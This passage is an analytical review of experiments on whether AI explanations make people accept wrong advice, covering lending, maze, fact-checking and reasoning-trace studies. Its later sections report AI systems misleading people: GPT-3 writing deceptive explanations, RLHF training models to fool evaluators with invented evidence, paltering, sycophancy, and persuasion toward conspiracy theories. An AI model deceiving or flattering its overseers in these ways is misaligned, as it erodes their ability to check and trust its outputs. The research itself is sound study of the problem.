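The adaptive version made people less likely to agree with the AI when its confidence was low, as the researchers intended, but it didn't improve their decisions overall. Someone who correctly doubts the AI's answer to an LSAT question still has to find the right one among the other three, and the warning didn't help with mistakes the AI made confidently.

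Everyone saw the AI's answer before committing to their own, and on the reviews the highlighting lay directly over the text they were judging. The researchers suspect that this anchored people to the AI's answer. If so, part of the effect comes from when an explanation appears rather than what it contains.

### Predicted profits and losses

Jakubik and colleagues tested explanations that forecast the outcome of each choice, a kind that approvers often see. They asked 121 people without lending expertise to decide on 12 loan applications, using data from the lending platform Lending Club. An AI recommended lending or refusing, and was right about eight applications and wrong about four. Participants knew it could be wrong because they had seen it make a mistake during training.

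A third of the participants saw only the recommendation. Another third also saw how much money the AI expected them to gain or lose by lending and by refusing. The remaining third saw how much weight the AI gave to each kind of information, such as credit score or monthly income. These are the results, with some rates worked out from the published accuracies:

| | Right advice accepted (H) | Wrong advice accepted (F) | d′ | c | Right decisions |
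| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recommendation only | 79.8% | 62.0% | 0.53 | −0.57 | 65.9% |
| With predicted gain or loss | 83.8% | 70.9% | 0.43 | −0.77 | 65.5% |
| With weights | 81.6% | 62.5% | 0.58 | −0.61 | 66.9% |

The forecasts raised acceptance of wrong advice by nine points and acceptance of right advice by four. Accuracy hardly changed. The researchers describe the result as a reduced ability to tell right advice from wrong, but d′, which measures that ability, fell only slightly. The clearer change is that people became more willing to accept advice in general.

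With about 40 people in each group and four wrong recommendations per person, the nine-point rise was not significant (p = .14), and a 95% interval would run from about −2 to 19 points. The researchers call the experiment a pilot study. It is useful mainly because it gives the rates for right and wrong advice separately.

Most of the increase came from forecasts of a loss. When the AI advised against a loan and predicted that lending would lose money, people followed the advice 80.6% of the time, compared with 70.7% when they saw no explanation. Jakubik and colleagues had expected this, because people tend to dislike a loss more than they like an equal gain. A forecast of a loss can therefore sway people even when it is wrong.

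The weights had almost no effect on acceptance of wrong advice. This isn't surprising, because the weights described the model as a whole and were the same for every application. They gave no new information after the first application, which makes them close to a placebic explanation. People may ignore an empty reason they have already seen 11 times.

### Plausible reasons for random answers

Sadeghi and colleagues went further and explained predictions that had no reasons behind them. Their 162 participants each made eight predictions, such as whether it would rain the next day, whether a person had a high risk of stroke, or whether water was safe to drink. A system called SAL3 then gave its prediction, and participants could keep their answer or change it. SAL3 was a random classifier, and the researchers chose cases so that it was right half the time.

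Half the conditions included an explanation built from real data. According to one message, 86.36% of people with similar values for the listed features had a low stroke risk. If fewer than 60% of the similar cases matched SAL3's answer, the message instead listed features that, if different, would have changed the prediction.

When participants disagreed with SAL3, those who saw explanations had about twice the odds of switching to its answer (odds ratio 2.18, 95% interval 1.04 to 4.56). With explanations, the estimated chance of switching rose from 71% to 87% among people with no confidence in their own prediction, and from 10% to 14% among confident people. People who saw explanations also said they trusted the system more.

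The researchers conclude that explanations can create unwarranted trust, but they did not separate switches to right answers from switches to wrong ones. The explanations may also have been more useful than intended. SAL3 was right in four of the six cases with a message about similar people, days or water samples, but in only two of the six with the other kind of message. A reader persuaded only by the first kind would have made better decisions. The experiment shows that plausible explanations can raise acceptance of an unreliable system, but not that they raised acceptance of wrong answers in particular.

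Sadeghi and colleagues also offer a theory of why studies get different results. If people can easily tell whether an answer is right, they will judge the answer itself, and an explanation will make little difference or expose a fault. Otherwise, they will look for other reasons to trust the answer, such as an explanation. This theory fits the opposite effects of meaningless highlighting on hotel reviews and on pictures of cats and dogs. The beer reviews fit less well, because people working alone got more than four in five of them right, and explanations still seem to have made them more accepting of mistakes.

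### Clinicians

Most of these participants were online workers with no special knowledge of the task, and Bansal and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to experts such as doctors. Doctors have more knowledge to check an explanation against, and more reason to care about the result.

In an experiment published in 2021 by Maia Jacobs and colleagues, clinicians chose antidepressants for hypothetical patients. They made worse choices when given wrong recommendations with brief, easily understood explanations than when they chose unaided. In 2023 Sarah Jabbour and colleagues gave hospital clinicians advice from a deliberately biased diagnostic model. The advice made their diagnoses less accurate, and showing them which parts of a chest X-ray the model had relied on did not undo this effect.

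Jabbour's experiment is evidence that an explanation can fail to protect experts from bad advice. It doesn't establish the stronger claim that explanations make experts *more* likely to accept bad advice. Both experiments also used written cases, so the clinicians had no patient in front of them.

### Accepting too much, or accepting the wrong things

If explanations make people too ready to accept, it might help to make them more sceptical. Guo and colleagues provide a way to estimate how much that would achieve. They start from the cases in which the person and the AI disagree, and compare four scores:

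- R₀, the score from always following the AI or never following it, whichever is better
- R, the score of an ideal judge who uses all the available information to decide when to follow the AI
- Rₘ, the score of an ideal judge who has to follow the AI as often as the real person does
- B, the real person's score

The loss from following the AI too often or too rarely is (R − Rₘ) / (R − R₀). The loss from following it on the wrong occasions, called discrimination loss, is (Rₘ − B) / (R − R₀).

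Suppose an approver and an AI disagree about 100 requests. In 40 of them, the details show that the AI is probably right, and it is right in 36. In the other 60, it is right in only 24. An approver who always followed the AI would make 60 right decisions. An ideal approver would follow it in the 40, overrule it in the 60, and make 72 right decisions.

The approver follows the AI 60 times and gets 62 decisions right. An ideal judge who also followed it 60 times would get 68 right, so the approver loses six correct decisions by choosing the wrong occasions to follow it. The approver loses another four by following the AI too often. Dividing these losses by 12, the most that good judgment could add, gives about 0.50 and 0.33.

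In the LSAT data from Bansal and colleagues, nearly all of the loss was discrimination loss. Explanations did not significantly reduce either this loss or the small loss from following the AI too often. On this analysis, a general warning to trust the AI less would have helped participants very little, because they needed help seeing which answers were wrong. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2026) later proposed explanations that highlight information the person is missing.

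There are two reasons for caution. The ideal judge is a demanding standard, because the main calculation assumes the judge could know the pattern of right and wrong answers in the data. The researchers got similar results with a cruder approximation that doesn't assume this. The small loss from overreliance also depends on the payoffs. LSAT participants gained or lost the same amount by accepting a wrong answer as by rejecting a right one. Accepting too readily does much more harm if a wrong approval destroys the only test records for a part still in use.

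### How large and how general the effect is

Two meta-analyses found that explanations rarely improve decisions. In 2022, Max Schemmer and colleagues found that people did better with explained AI advice than with no advice, but no better than with unexplained advice. In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues found that people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone, and that explanations did not reliably change this. Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues (2024) likewise write in *Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration* that such teams have rarely outperformed both the person and the AI working alone.

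Those results concern decision quality, and a null result there can hide a sizeable rise in the acceptance of wrong advice. The studies that report this acceptance separately have mixed results. In the lending experiment, showing predicted profits and losses raised it by nine points, and showing the weights raised it by half a point. In the used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues, a language model's written explanation raised it by about two points. None of these increases is distinguishable from zero. For the book reviews, explanations apparently lowered the acceptance of wrong advice.

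Jakubik and colleagues describe other work as inconclusive but leaning towards more overreliance. They cite a 2021 comparison by van der Waa and colleagues, in which people followed advice more often when it came with a rule or examples of similar cases, including when the advice was wrong. They also cite studies that point to underreliance. The reanalysis by Berger and colleagues also found no clear pattern.

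A typical explanation probably raises acceptance of wrong advice by a few percentage points at most, though the effect is larger when people are unsure of themselves or the explanation predicts a loss. There is stronger evidence that explanations don't *reduce* acceptance of wrong advice, at least when they are highlighted words, feature weights or short arguments. Most of this evidence comes from lay people advised by systems that were wrong between a sixth and half of the time. We can infer little from it about how experts respond to a system that is nearly always right, which gives them few chances to learn what a mistake looks like.

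Larger experiments could settle the size of the effect. The lending study had about 40 people per group. If people vary as much as they did in that study, and each sees four wrong recommendations, researchers would need about 360 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point rise in acceptance.

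## Explanations that help people catch errors

Some explanations have led people to accept wrong advice less often, apparently because the explanations let people check an answer much faster than they could work it out.

### The cost of checking

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, treat overreliance as a choice about effort. Someone who receives advice can do the task alone, check the advice, or accept it without checking. The last option takes no effort but risks an error. People weigh these options, not always consciously, and choose the one that seems most worthwhile.

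On this account, an explanation reduces overreliance if checking costs less with it than without it, and if the expected loss from an error is greater than the cost of checking with it. For one person and one decision, a simple version is:

k₁ < wL < k₀

Here k₁ and k₀ are the effort of checking with and without the explanation, w is the chance that the advice is wrong, and L is the loss from accepting wrong advice. If k₀ were also less than wL, the person would check anyway, and the explanation would only save effort. The formula assumes that a check catches every error.

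Suppose the office administrator believes that 5% of deletion requests are wrong and that a wrong deletion creates 200 minutes of work. The expected loss from accepting a request unread is 10 minutes. Finding revision C and comparing it with the old test records takes 25 minutes, so he accepts the request unread. He checks the request if it includes a link that opens the old and new records side by side, because checking then takes only one minute.

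If the agent improves until only one request in 400 is wrong, the expected loss per request falls to half a minute, and he stops opening the link. The few remaining errors then get through, however clear the explanation is. He may also stop if the engineers bear the loss and he considers only his own losses.

Time pressure also makes checking harder. Vasconcelos and colleagues cite a study in which clinicians had no time for explanations of individual predictions and asked instead for clinical evidence that the tool worked.

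### Finding the way out of a maze

To test the account, Vasconcelos and colleagues asked 731 online workers which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI recommended an exit and was right 80% of the time, about as often as people working alone had been in pilot studies. Easy mazes were 10 squares wide, medium ones 25 and hard ones 50.

In the main comparison, half the participants saw only the recommended exit, and the other half also saw the AI's path to it highlighted on the maze. When the exit was wrong, the path went through a wall, so anyone who followed it could find the mistake. Another experiment replaced the highlighted path with written directions ("left, up, right"). In a third experiment, participants earned either one cent or 50 cents for each maze they got right.

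The table shows how many times higher the odds of accepting a wrong answer were in the first condition than in the second. The figures are converted from the published estimates, which appear to be log-odds.

| Comparison | Mazes | Ratio of odds | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exit only, against exit with path | Easy | 1.2 | 0.2 to 8.8 |
| Exit only, against exit with path | Medium | 2.5 | 0.7 to 8.0 |
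| Exit only, against exit with path | Hard | 5.7 | 2.4 to 16 |
| Written directions, against path | Medium | 5.1 | 1.7 to 16 |
| Written directions, against path | Hard | 5.1 | 2.0 to 13 |
| One cent, against 50 cents | Hard | 2.5 | 1.5 to 4.3 |

On hard mazes, someone who would otherwise accept half of the wrong answers would accept about 15% of them when shown the path.

Written directions described a route just as fully but didn't help. People who received them accepted about as many wrong answers as people who saw only the exit. They didn't accept detectably more, so the long, hard-to-use explanation does not seem to have reassured them.

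Higher pay reduced overreliance, as the account predicts. Pay could work here because anyone can check a maze with enough effort.

In a small exploratory experiment, 15 people saw a path that turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none accepted a wrong answer. People evidently reject advice when they can see that it is wrong. But a system that can detect the crossing could withhold the answer, so designers will rarely be able to offer an explanation this clear.

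The last experiment measured how much people valued the path. They could earn 100 credits for solving a maze when shown only the recommended exit, or fewer credits when also shown the path. They gave up about 17 more credits for the path on medium mazes than on easy ones.

The finding for hard mazes is fairly solid, because the pay experiment repeated it with new participants and found a larger benefit. The evidence that explanations help more as tasks get harder is weaker. The researchers say they confirmed that the path made no difference on easy mazes, but the interval for that result runs from a fivefold increase in the odds of overreliance to a ninefold reduction. A rough comparison of the easy and hard results can't rule out that the path helped equally on both.

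### What the reader can verify

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the answer. They compare the maze to a class of problems in computer science whose solutions are slow to find but quick to check.

Highlighted words in a review rarely let a reader check an AI system's label. In Fok and Weld's example, a film review opens by praising the special effects and ends by calling the film terrible. The AI system labels the review positive and highlights the praise. The highlighted words are favourable, but the reader can't tell whether the label is right without reading the rest.

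Highlighting works when a single sentence in a trusted source settles the question, as when someone asks where Einstein was born and the system highlights the sentence that names Ulm.

If a check reveals only a share s of the errors, its expected benefit in the cost-benefit formula is swL instead of wL. This share is 1 for the path through the maze but close to zero for the highlighted praise, so even a quick look at the highlighting is hardly worth the effort.

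Fok and Weld also argue that an explanation's faithfulness to the AI's reasoning matters little for a single decision. In a maze, a path that crosses no walls proves that the exit is right, even if the AI found the exit in some other way.

As evidence, Fok and Weld classified 29 tasks from earlier studies. They judged that explanations enabled verification in five, and in all five, people with explained advice did better than people alone or the AI alone. It was not clear that explanations had produced such a gain in any of the other 24. This split is weaker evidence than it looks, because they made these judgments after the results were public, and "enables verification" leaves room for interpretation.

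A forecast is harder to verify. Suppose an AI system recommends a loan because it predicts that the applicant will repay it. No one can check that prediction when the loan is made. A good explanation can still let the loan officer check parts of the forecast, such as the income figure it used or the share of similar applicants who repaid, and the officer could then catch a mistyped income. But if 20% of such applicants default for reasons nobody can foresee, a fifth of these recommendations will be wrong even after a perfect check.

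Accepting a wrong forecast may also not always be a mistake. Fok and Weld imagine two identical loan applications that receive the same advice, but one borrower repays and the other defaults. If we count every accepted wrong recommendation as overreliance, the loan officer relied on the advice properly in one case and improperly in the other, despite having the same information in both. Fok and Weld would instead ask whether the AI was *expected* to do better than the person. That is a fairer standard for forecasts, but it requires a reliable record of how both have done.

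### Deciding before seeing the advice

An explanation can't help people who don't read it. Doctors have tried to prevent hasty diagnoses with "cognitive forcing", a step such as a checklist or a pause that makes people think at the moment of decision. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, applied the idea to AI advice.

They showed 199 online workers photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that was low in them. A simulated AI suggested replacements, with explanations, and was right about three quarters of the meals. Some participants saw its suggestion immediately. Others had to decide first and could then revise their answer, or had to wait 30 seconds, or had to click a button to see the suggestion. These are the results for identifying the ingredient to remove:

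| | Immediate explanation | Cognitive forcing | No AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | 64% | 48% | – |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 8% | 27% | 49% |
| Correct overall | 56% | 57% | 42% |

Forcing reduced overreliance but didn't improve overall accuracy, and when the AI was wrong, people still did much worse than people without an AI. The averages imply that when the AI was right, people were right about 72% of the time if they saw its suggestion immediately and about 67% of the time with forcing. If these figures approximate how often people accepted right advice, forcing raised d′, which measures how well they told right advice from wrong, from about 0.2 to 0.5. It also raised c, which measures their reluctance to accept any advice, from about −0.5 to −0.2.

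For the full decision, which included choosing the replacement, overreliance fell slightly, from 30% to 26%, but the drop was not statistically significant. The three forcing designs did not differ detectably, so the experiment doesn't show whether deciding first works better than waiting.

The researchers report that people disliked the forcing designs, which helped them most, although the average difference in liking was small and not significant (3.78 against 3.62 out of 5). The difference was clearer among people with a high need for cognition, who also trusted the forcing designs less.

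People who enjoy thinking also seemed to gain more from forcing. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised their success on the full decision from 2% to 11%, and everyone else's from 3% to 6%. But the two groups gained almost equally in identifying the ingredient to remove (21 and 17 points). Buçinca and colleagues tested each group separately instead of testing the difference between them, so the evidence that forcing helps people who enjoy thinking more than others is weak.

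### Changing how confident people are

Deciding before seeing an AI's answer may do little for people who have no confidence in their own decision. In *The Impact and Feasibility of Self-Confidence Shaping for AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Takayanagi, Hashimoto and colleagues (2025) asked 121 people to predict whether share prices would rise or fall, based on short summaries of companies' calls with analysts. Participants used a slider to give their prediction and their confidence in it, then saw an AI prediction and could change their answer.

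When people disagreed with the AI, those who were unconfident switched to its answer 43.2% of the time if it was wrong and 41.2% if it was right, so they were not telling right answers from wrong ones. Confident people switched 20.9% of the time if it was wrong and 27.9% if it was right. In the bell-curve model, d′, which measures the ability to tell right from wrong answers, was about zero for the unconfident and 0.2 for the confident. The groups differed mainly in how readily they accepted the AI's answer, as measured by c, which was 0.2 for the unconfident and 0.7 for the confident, with higher values meaning less readiness to accept.

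Takayanagi and colleagues suggest that adjusting people's self-confidence could improve the performance of people and AI together by nearly 50%. That figure is the relative change in how often people switched, not a gain in accuracy. They also measured confidence instead of changing it, so confident people may have differed in other ways, such as knowing more about shares.

Even if people's confidence in their own judgment is the cause, raising it would make them reject correct advice as well as wrong advice. A designer would need to know when the AI was wrong to know whose confidence to raise.

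One method the researchers propose is to change the tone of the text. People were more confident after reading a positive or negative version of a summary than after reading a neutral version with the same facts. Tone can therefore make an approver more confident without telling them anything new about the decision.

### Testing the account

The cost-benefit account can explain several earlier failures. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that judging reviews was so easy that explanations saved no effort, and that the arguments about law-school questions were as hard to assess as the questions themselves. In Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023), Vasconcelos says that developers have few techniques that make checking much easier than doing the task, and may need to build some.

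The account is less successful with explanations that do harm. A person can ignore an explanation with almost no effort, so an unhelpful one should leave overreliance unchanged. Yet in the lending experiment, forecasts of profit and loss seemed to increase overreliance. Those forecasts may have made errors seem less likely, which would lower w. But if an explanation can reduce overreliance by making checking easier and increase it by lowering w, the account can fit any result.

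The researchers have already used some of this flexibility. They predicted that the path would reduce overreliance in medium mazes, and when they couldn't confirm this, they suggested that the mazes weren't hard enough. They also explain cognitive forcing in two ways, first saying that it makes the task harder and then that it makes relying on the AI take more effort.

They had also begun two studies in which people answered questions about Wikipedia passages, with the answer highlighted. They stopped both early because the effect did not seem large, and concluded that even five paragraphs were easy to skim. That may be true, since many participants said they had skimmed. But Fok and Weld give highlighting the answer in a trusted source as an example of a verifiable explanation.

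The wording of the hypothesis has changed too. In *When Do XAI Methods Work?* (2022), an earlier paper on the first maze experiment, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues predicted that harder tasks would reduce overreliance among people given explanations. The 2023 paper predicts that harder tasks will widen the gap in overreliance between people with and without explanations, which could happen even if overreliance rises in both groups. The researchers' preregistered predictions for each maze size stayed the same.

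Chen, Liao and colleagues offer a rival account in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, emphasising how people reconcile an AI's advice with their own intuition. Someone who sees a classifier identify a dog by the grass behind it may reject the answer because the reason looks silly, without weighing the effort of checking.

Fok and Weld make a testable prediction about a maze with three exits, where the task is to find the nearest one. They expect that showing readers a path to the recommended exit won't help, because they would still have to search for shorter routes, but that showing the shortest path to each of the three exits will. Even then, readers would have to trust that each path is the shortest to its exit.

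A fair test of the cost-benefit account would measure the effort of checking before anyone sees the results. Suppose people in a pilot study need ten minutes to check an answer unaided and 30 seconds with an explanation that exposes every error. One answer in five is wrong, and the bonus for a right answer is large enough to justify 30 seconds of work but not ten minutes. If a large group of new participants accepted as many wrong answers with the explanation as without it, that would be strong evidence against the account.

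## Explanations written by language models

A language model can now write a fluent, specific and relevant argument for almost any answer, right or wrong. Bansal and colleagues had to write their own arguments for wrong answers to law-school questions. A few years later, in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT why a wrong answer was correct and made only minor edits to its replies.

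The case a language model writes for an answer usually tells the reader something new, so it isn't placebic. It is often a justification rather than an explanation, but researchers use the word "explanation" for both. Its weakness as evidence is that the model might have written an equally convincing case for the opposite answer.

Suppose 80% of an AI agent's requests are right, and it writes a convincing case for 95% of the right ones. If it also writes one for 30% of the wrong requests, a convincing case raises the chance that a request is right from 80% to 93%. If it writes one for 90% of the wrong requests, the chance rises only to 81%. An approver who reads a single request can't tell which of these rates applies.

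### Fact-checking with ChatGPT or Wikipedia

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, asked 80 online workers to judge 20 claims each. Half the claims were false, and the people who wrote them had tried to make them hard to judge. Some participants saw only the claim. Others also saw ten Wikipedia passages, a paragraph in which ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) used those passages to explain why the claim was true or false, or both the passages and the explanation. The last group saw one ChatGPT argument for the claim and one against it. ChatGPT's verdict was right for 78% of the claims.

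| What people saw | Correct when ChatGPT was right | Correct when ChatGPT was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Arguments for and against | 73% | 56% |

Overall, people were right 74% of the time with the explanation and 73% with the passages, and they took one minute per claim with the explanation instead of two and a half. But the kinds of mistakes they made differed greatly. With the explanation, they accepted about two thirds of ChatGPT's errors.

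Seeing both arguments helped people avoid those errors but also led them to accept fewer of ChatGPT's correct verdicts. If we count agreement with ChatGPT's verdict as acceptance, sensitivity (d′) was about the same with one argument (0.74) as with two (0.76). The criterion (c) rose from −0.76 to −0.23, so people became less ready to agree with ChatGPT but no better at telling when it was wrong. Sensitivity was slightly higher with the passages, at 0.91.

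Each group had only 16 people, so these figures are rough. The drop from 49% to 35% has a 95% interval of about −3 to 31 points. Because no group saw ChatGPT's verdict without an explanation, the experiment can't show how much of the overreliance came from the reasons and how much from the verdict.

People who caught a wrong explanation most often said that it contradicted itself (41% of the reasons they gave). One claim was that Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York. ChatGPT called the claim false, then wrote that he died in Osterville, Massachusetts, and was buried in the Bronx.

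### Sources and contradictions

Kim and colleagues did include answers without explanations. They gave 308 people eight hard factual questions each, along with answers from a fictional language model called Theta, which was right half the time. Each answer came with an explanation, three clickable sources, both or neither.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted (H) | Wrong answers accepted (F) | d′ | c |
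| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.33 | −0.61 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.17 | −0.86 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.15 | −0.55 |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.10 | −0.79 |

A negative d′ means people accepted wrong answers more often than right ones. This happened because the researchers chose questions that fewer than half of a pilot group had answered correctly, so the wrong answers tended to sound more plausible.

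Explanations raised acceptance of both right and wrong answers. The rise for right answers is well established (p = .002), but the 4.6-point rise for wrong answers is uncertain (rough 95% interval −2 to 11 points). Sources seem to have helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. They raised acceptance of right answers by six points and lowered acceptance of wrong ones by ten, as we would expect if they made the answers easier to check.

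Yet 189 of the 308 people never clicked on a source. When Theta was wrong, people got the answer right 37% of the time if they clicked and 24% if they didn't. People who click may be more careful, so clicking may not account for the whole difference. The sources were real and mostly accurate, and Kim and colleagues warn that poor sources could make a wrong answer look more trustworthy.

Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In one, Theta answered that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People still accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers that came with contradictory explanations, compared with 83.3% of those with consistent ones. The contradictions arose by accident, so something else about those three questions could explain the difference.

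### Deceptive explanations of headlines

*Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) tested explanations that GPT-3, an early language model, had written to support false verdicts. The 1,192 participants rated 20 news headlines or trivia statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), then saw an AI verdict on each and could revise their rating. About half the verdicts were wrong. Some participants saw only the verdict, and others also saw GPT-3's explanation.

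A wrong verdict alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding an explanation increased these effects by 0.32 and 0.72 points. For trivia, explanations had no detectable additional effect. The researchers suggest that people have little invested in trivia and don't need a reason to change their minds. Verdicts alone had already changed beliefs about trivia by 1.2 to 2.6 points, so explanations could add less.

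Danry and colleagues also report that deceptive explanations changed people's ratings of headlines more than honest ones did, by 0.3 to 0.4 points. They had not planned this comparison in advance, and it may be unfair. If people already lean towards the truth, an honest verdict mostly matches their view and gives them little reason to change their ratings.

The researchers then looked at whether each explanation was logically valid, meaning that if the explanation were true, the verdict would have to be right. In one invalid explanation, GPT-3 supported a false headline about Michelle Obama filing for divorce with an unrelated quotation about an election, which would prove nothing even if it were genuine. People believed false headlines 0.35 points less when the deceptive explanation was invalid (p = .02). Validity had no significant effect for true headlines or for false trivia.

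The researchers conclude that teaching people logic could protect them. But this would help only against explanations with bad logic, and a model can easily write a valid argument from an invented fact. The evidence is also weaker than the p-value implies. They treated each person's 20 ratings as independent, which probably makes the results look more certain than they are. Some of their labels are also doubtful. For example, they counted the statement that Elon Musk had offered to buy Facebook as valid support for a headline that he had offered to buy Facebook and then delete it.

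People who said they knew more about a false headline's topic were, if anything, more persuaded by a deceptive explanation. Their knowledge was self-reported, so this may reflect overconfidence rather than expertise.

### Showing a model's reasoning

Reasoning models write intermediate text, called a reasoning trace, before they answer. Companies often show users a summary of it. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested whether this text helps people who can't solve the problem themselves. They gave high-school graduates eight problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, with answers from DeepSeek R1. Four answers were right and four wrong, and participants earned 25 cents for each one they judged correctly.

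The table gives the share of answers people judged to be right, with some rates worked out from the published figures.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted (H) | Wrong answers accepted (F) | d′ | c |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 61% | 53% | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| Summary of the trace | 65% | 52% | 0.3 | −0.2 |
| Full trace | 76% | 55% | 0.6 | −0.4 |
| A case for the answer | 75% | 58% | 0.5 | −0.4 |
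| Cases for and against | 68% | 47% | 0.5 | −0.2 |

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided cases persuade people whether or not the answer is right, and that only the two-sided version helps people tell right answers from wrong ones. Their figures don't support such a sharp contrast. The full trace raised acceptance of right answers by 15 points and of wrong ones by only two, and it helped people tell the two apart about as well as the two-sided version did. False trust, which the researchers define as the share of accepted answers that were wrong, was highest when people saw no explanation.

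With 25 people per condition, each judging four wrong answers, a difference of less than about 14 points in the acceptance of wrong answers could easily be due to chance. No condition differed that much from the answer alone. The two-sided version looks better here than in the study by Si and colleagues, where it changed only people's readiness to accept, but neither experiment is large enough to be conclusive.

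*Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025) reports that people's final decisions agreed with the AI 88.7% of the time without its reasoning, 90.0% with a brief version and 90.7% with an extensive one. The researchers then gave people relevant information and told them the AI lacked it. Agreement fell to 77.3% without the reasoning, 81.3% with the brief version and 81.7% with the extensive one. These figures don't separate right advice from wrong.

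The extra information therefore lowered agreement by 11.4 points when people saw no reasoning and by about nine points when they did. With the reasoning in view, people still used what they knew, but apparently gave it a little less weight. The length of the reasoning made no detectable difference, unlike in the study by Steyvers and colleagues, where longer explanations made people more confident in an answer.

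### Training on approval

Developers commonly train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and the developers train the first model to produce outputs that the second rates highly. If people give high ratings to wrong answers that look right, the training rewards the model for producing such answers.

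Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured how well people could judge a model's outputs before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In one task, a model answered a question about a long passage and argued for its answer, and 35 experienced readers had three minutes to judge it. The researchers trained one version of this model with ratings of similar arguments and another with general ratings of chatbots. In the other task, ten students had ten minutes to judge whether a program was correct. The researchers had too few human ratings of programs, so they rewarded programs that passed two simple tests, which resembled the checks people made.

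| Task and training | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after | Evaluators' error rate, before and after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Questions, task-specific ratings | 41.0%, 65.1% | 42.9%, 58.5% |
| Questions, general ratings | 46.7%, 70.2% | 40.8%, 48.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 29.6%, 47.9% | 31.3%, 45.7% |

People approved more outputs after the training, although the outputs were barely more likely to be correct. The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and tested them a little more, so less effort doesn't explain their mistakes.

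The untrained model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, while the trained model argued more consistently and invented more convincing evidence. Training had removed some of the contradictions that people use to catch errors. The trained model's wrong programs were harder to read than those it wrote before training but passed the students' own tests, so better presentation can't explain why people accepted more of them.

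However, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems in the original study's code. During training, the software cut the passages so short that 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The model that predicted the ratings wasn't given the passage, so it could reward an argument for sounding good but couldn't check the answer.

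Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with general ratings, using a newer model and the full passages. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, the opposite of the original result. They did not repeat the tests with human evaluators, the task-specific training or the programming experiment, but they found that the software had also cut off about a third of the programming prompts.

The original experiment is therefore poor evidence about how much ordinary RLHF misleads people. It still shows that training can make wrong answers much more convincing when the rater can't check an answer and the model lacks the information to get it right. Chandna and colleagues accept the general concern and say that training on user feedback has already given models in commercial use an incentive to mislead people.

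*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that RLHF increased the share of responses with the top satisfaction rating by 48%, to more than 80%. On a benchmark called Marketplace, RLHF also increased unverified claims, vague wording, empty rhetoric and paltering (using true statements to mislead). Empty rhetoric is close to a placebic reason, so training on satisfaction may produce empty reasons as well as convincing errors. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes a similar mechanism for flattery, in which raters' preference for responses that agree with a user's premise can teach a model to agree even when the premise is false.

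### Persuasion by conversation

An approver who can question an AI agent gets more than one explanation from it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. AI systems were more persuasive than professional canvassers and world-championship debaters, even when the experts chose their issues, researched them beforehand and could win bonuses of £1,000.

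The advantage seems to have come from supplying a lot of information quickly. After coaching, the experts could match an AI system that had to write at human speed and in messages of human length. This fits the idea that people treat the amount of information as a sign of a strong argument, but more information can also make a better case.

How well a language model persuades people doesn't depend much on whether it is right. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a language model, which was told to argue for or against the theory and allowed to lie. The model could substantially raise or lower belief, and arguing against the theory was not consistently more effective than arguing for it. People rated the model as more informative when it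 argued for the conspiracy. But arguing against the theory produced more of the large changes in belief, and later corrections reversed the effect of arguing for it.

### Compared with empty reasons

The studies by Kim and colleagues and Palod and colleagues allow the closest comparison with empty reasons, because they report acceptance with and without an explanation. Model-written explanations shown without sources or a case against the answer raised acceptance of right answers by 4 to 15 percentage points and changed acceptance of wrong answers by −1 to 5 points. The explanations in the used-car study by Mishra and colleagues had effects within the same ranges. When sources were already shown, adding an explanation raised acceptance of wrong answers by 9 points. Showing cases both for and against the answer lowered acceptance of wrong answers by 6 points.

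In the copier study, an empty reason raised agreement by 12.5 percentage points across all favours and by 33 points for small ones, though with very wide margins of error. So there is no sign that a well-written explanation raises acceptance more than an empty reason can. But granting a favour is very different from accepting an answer, and Kim's participants already accepted 78% of the wrong answers without an explanation, so an explanation could raise acceptance by at most 22 points.

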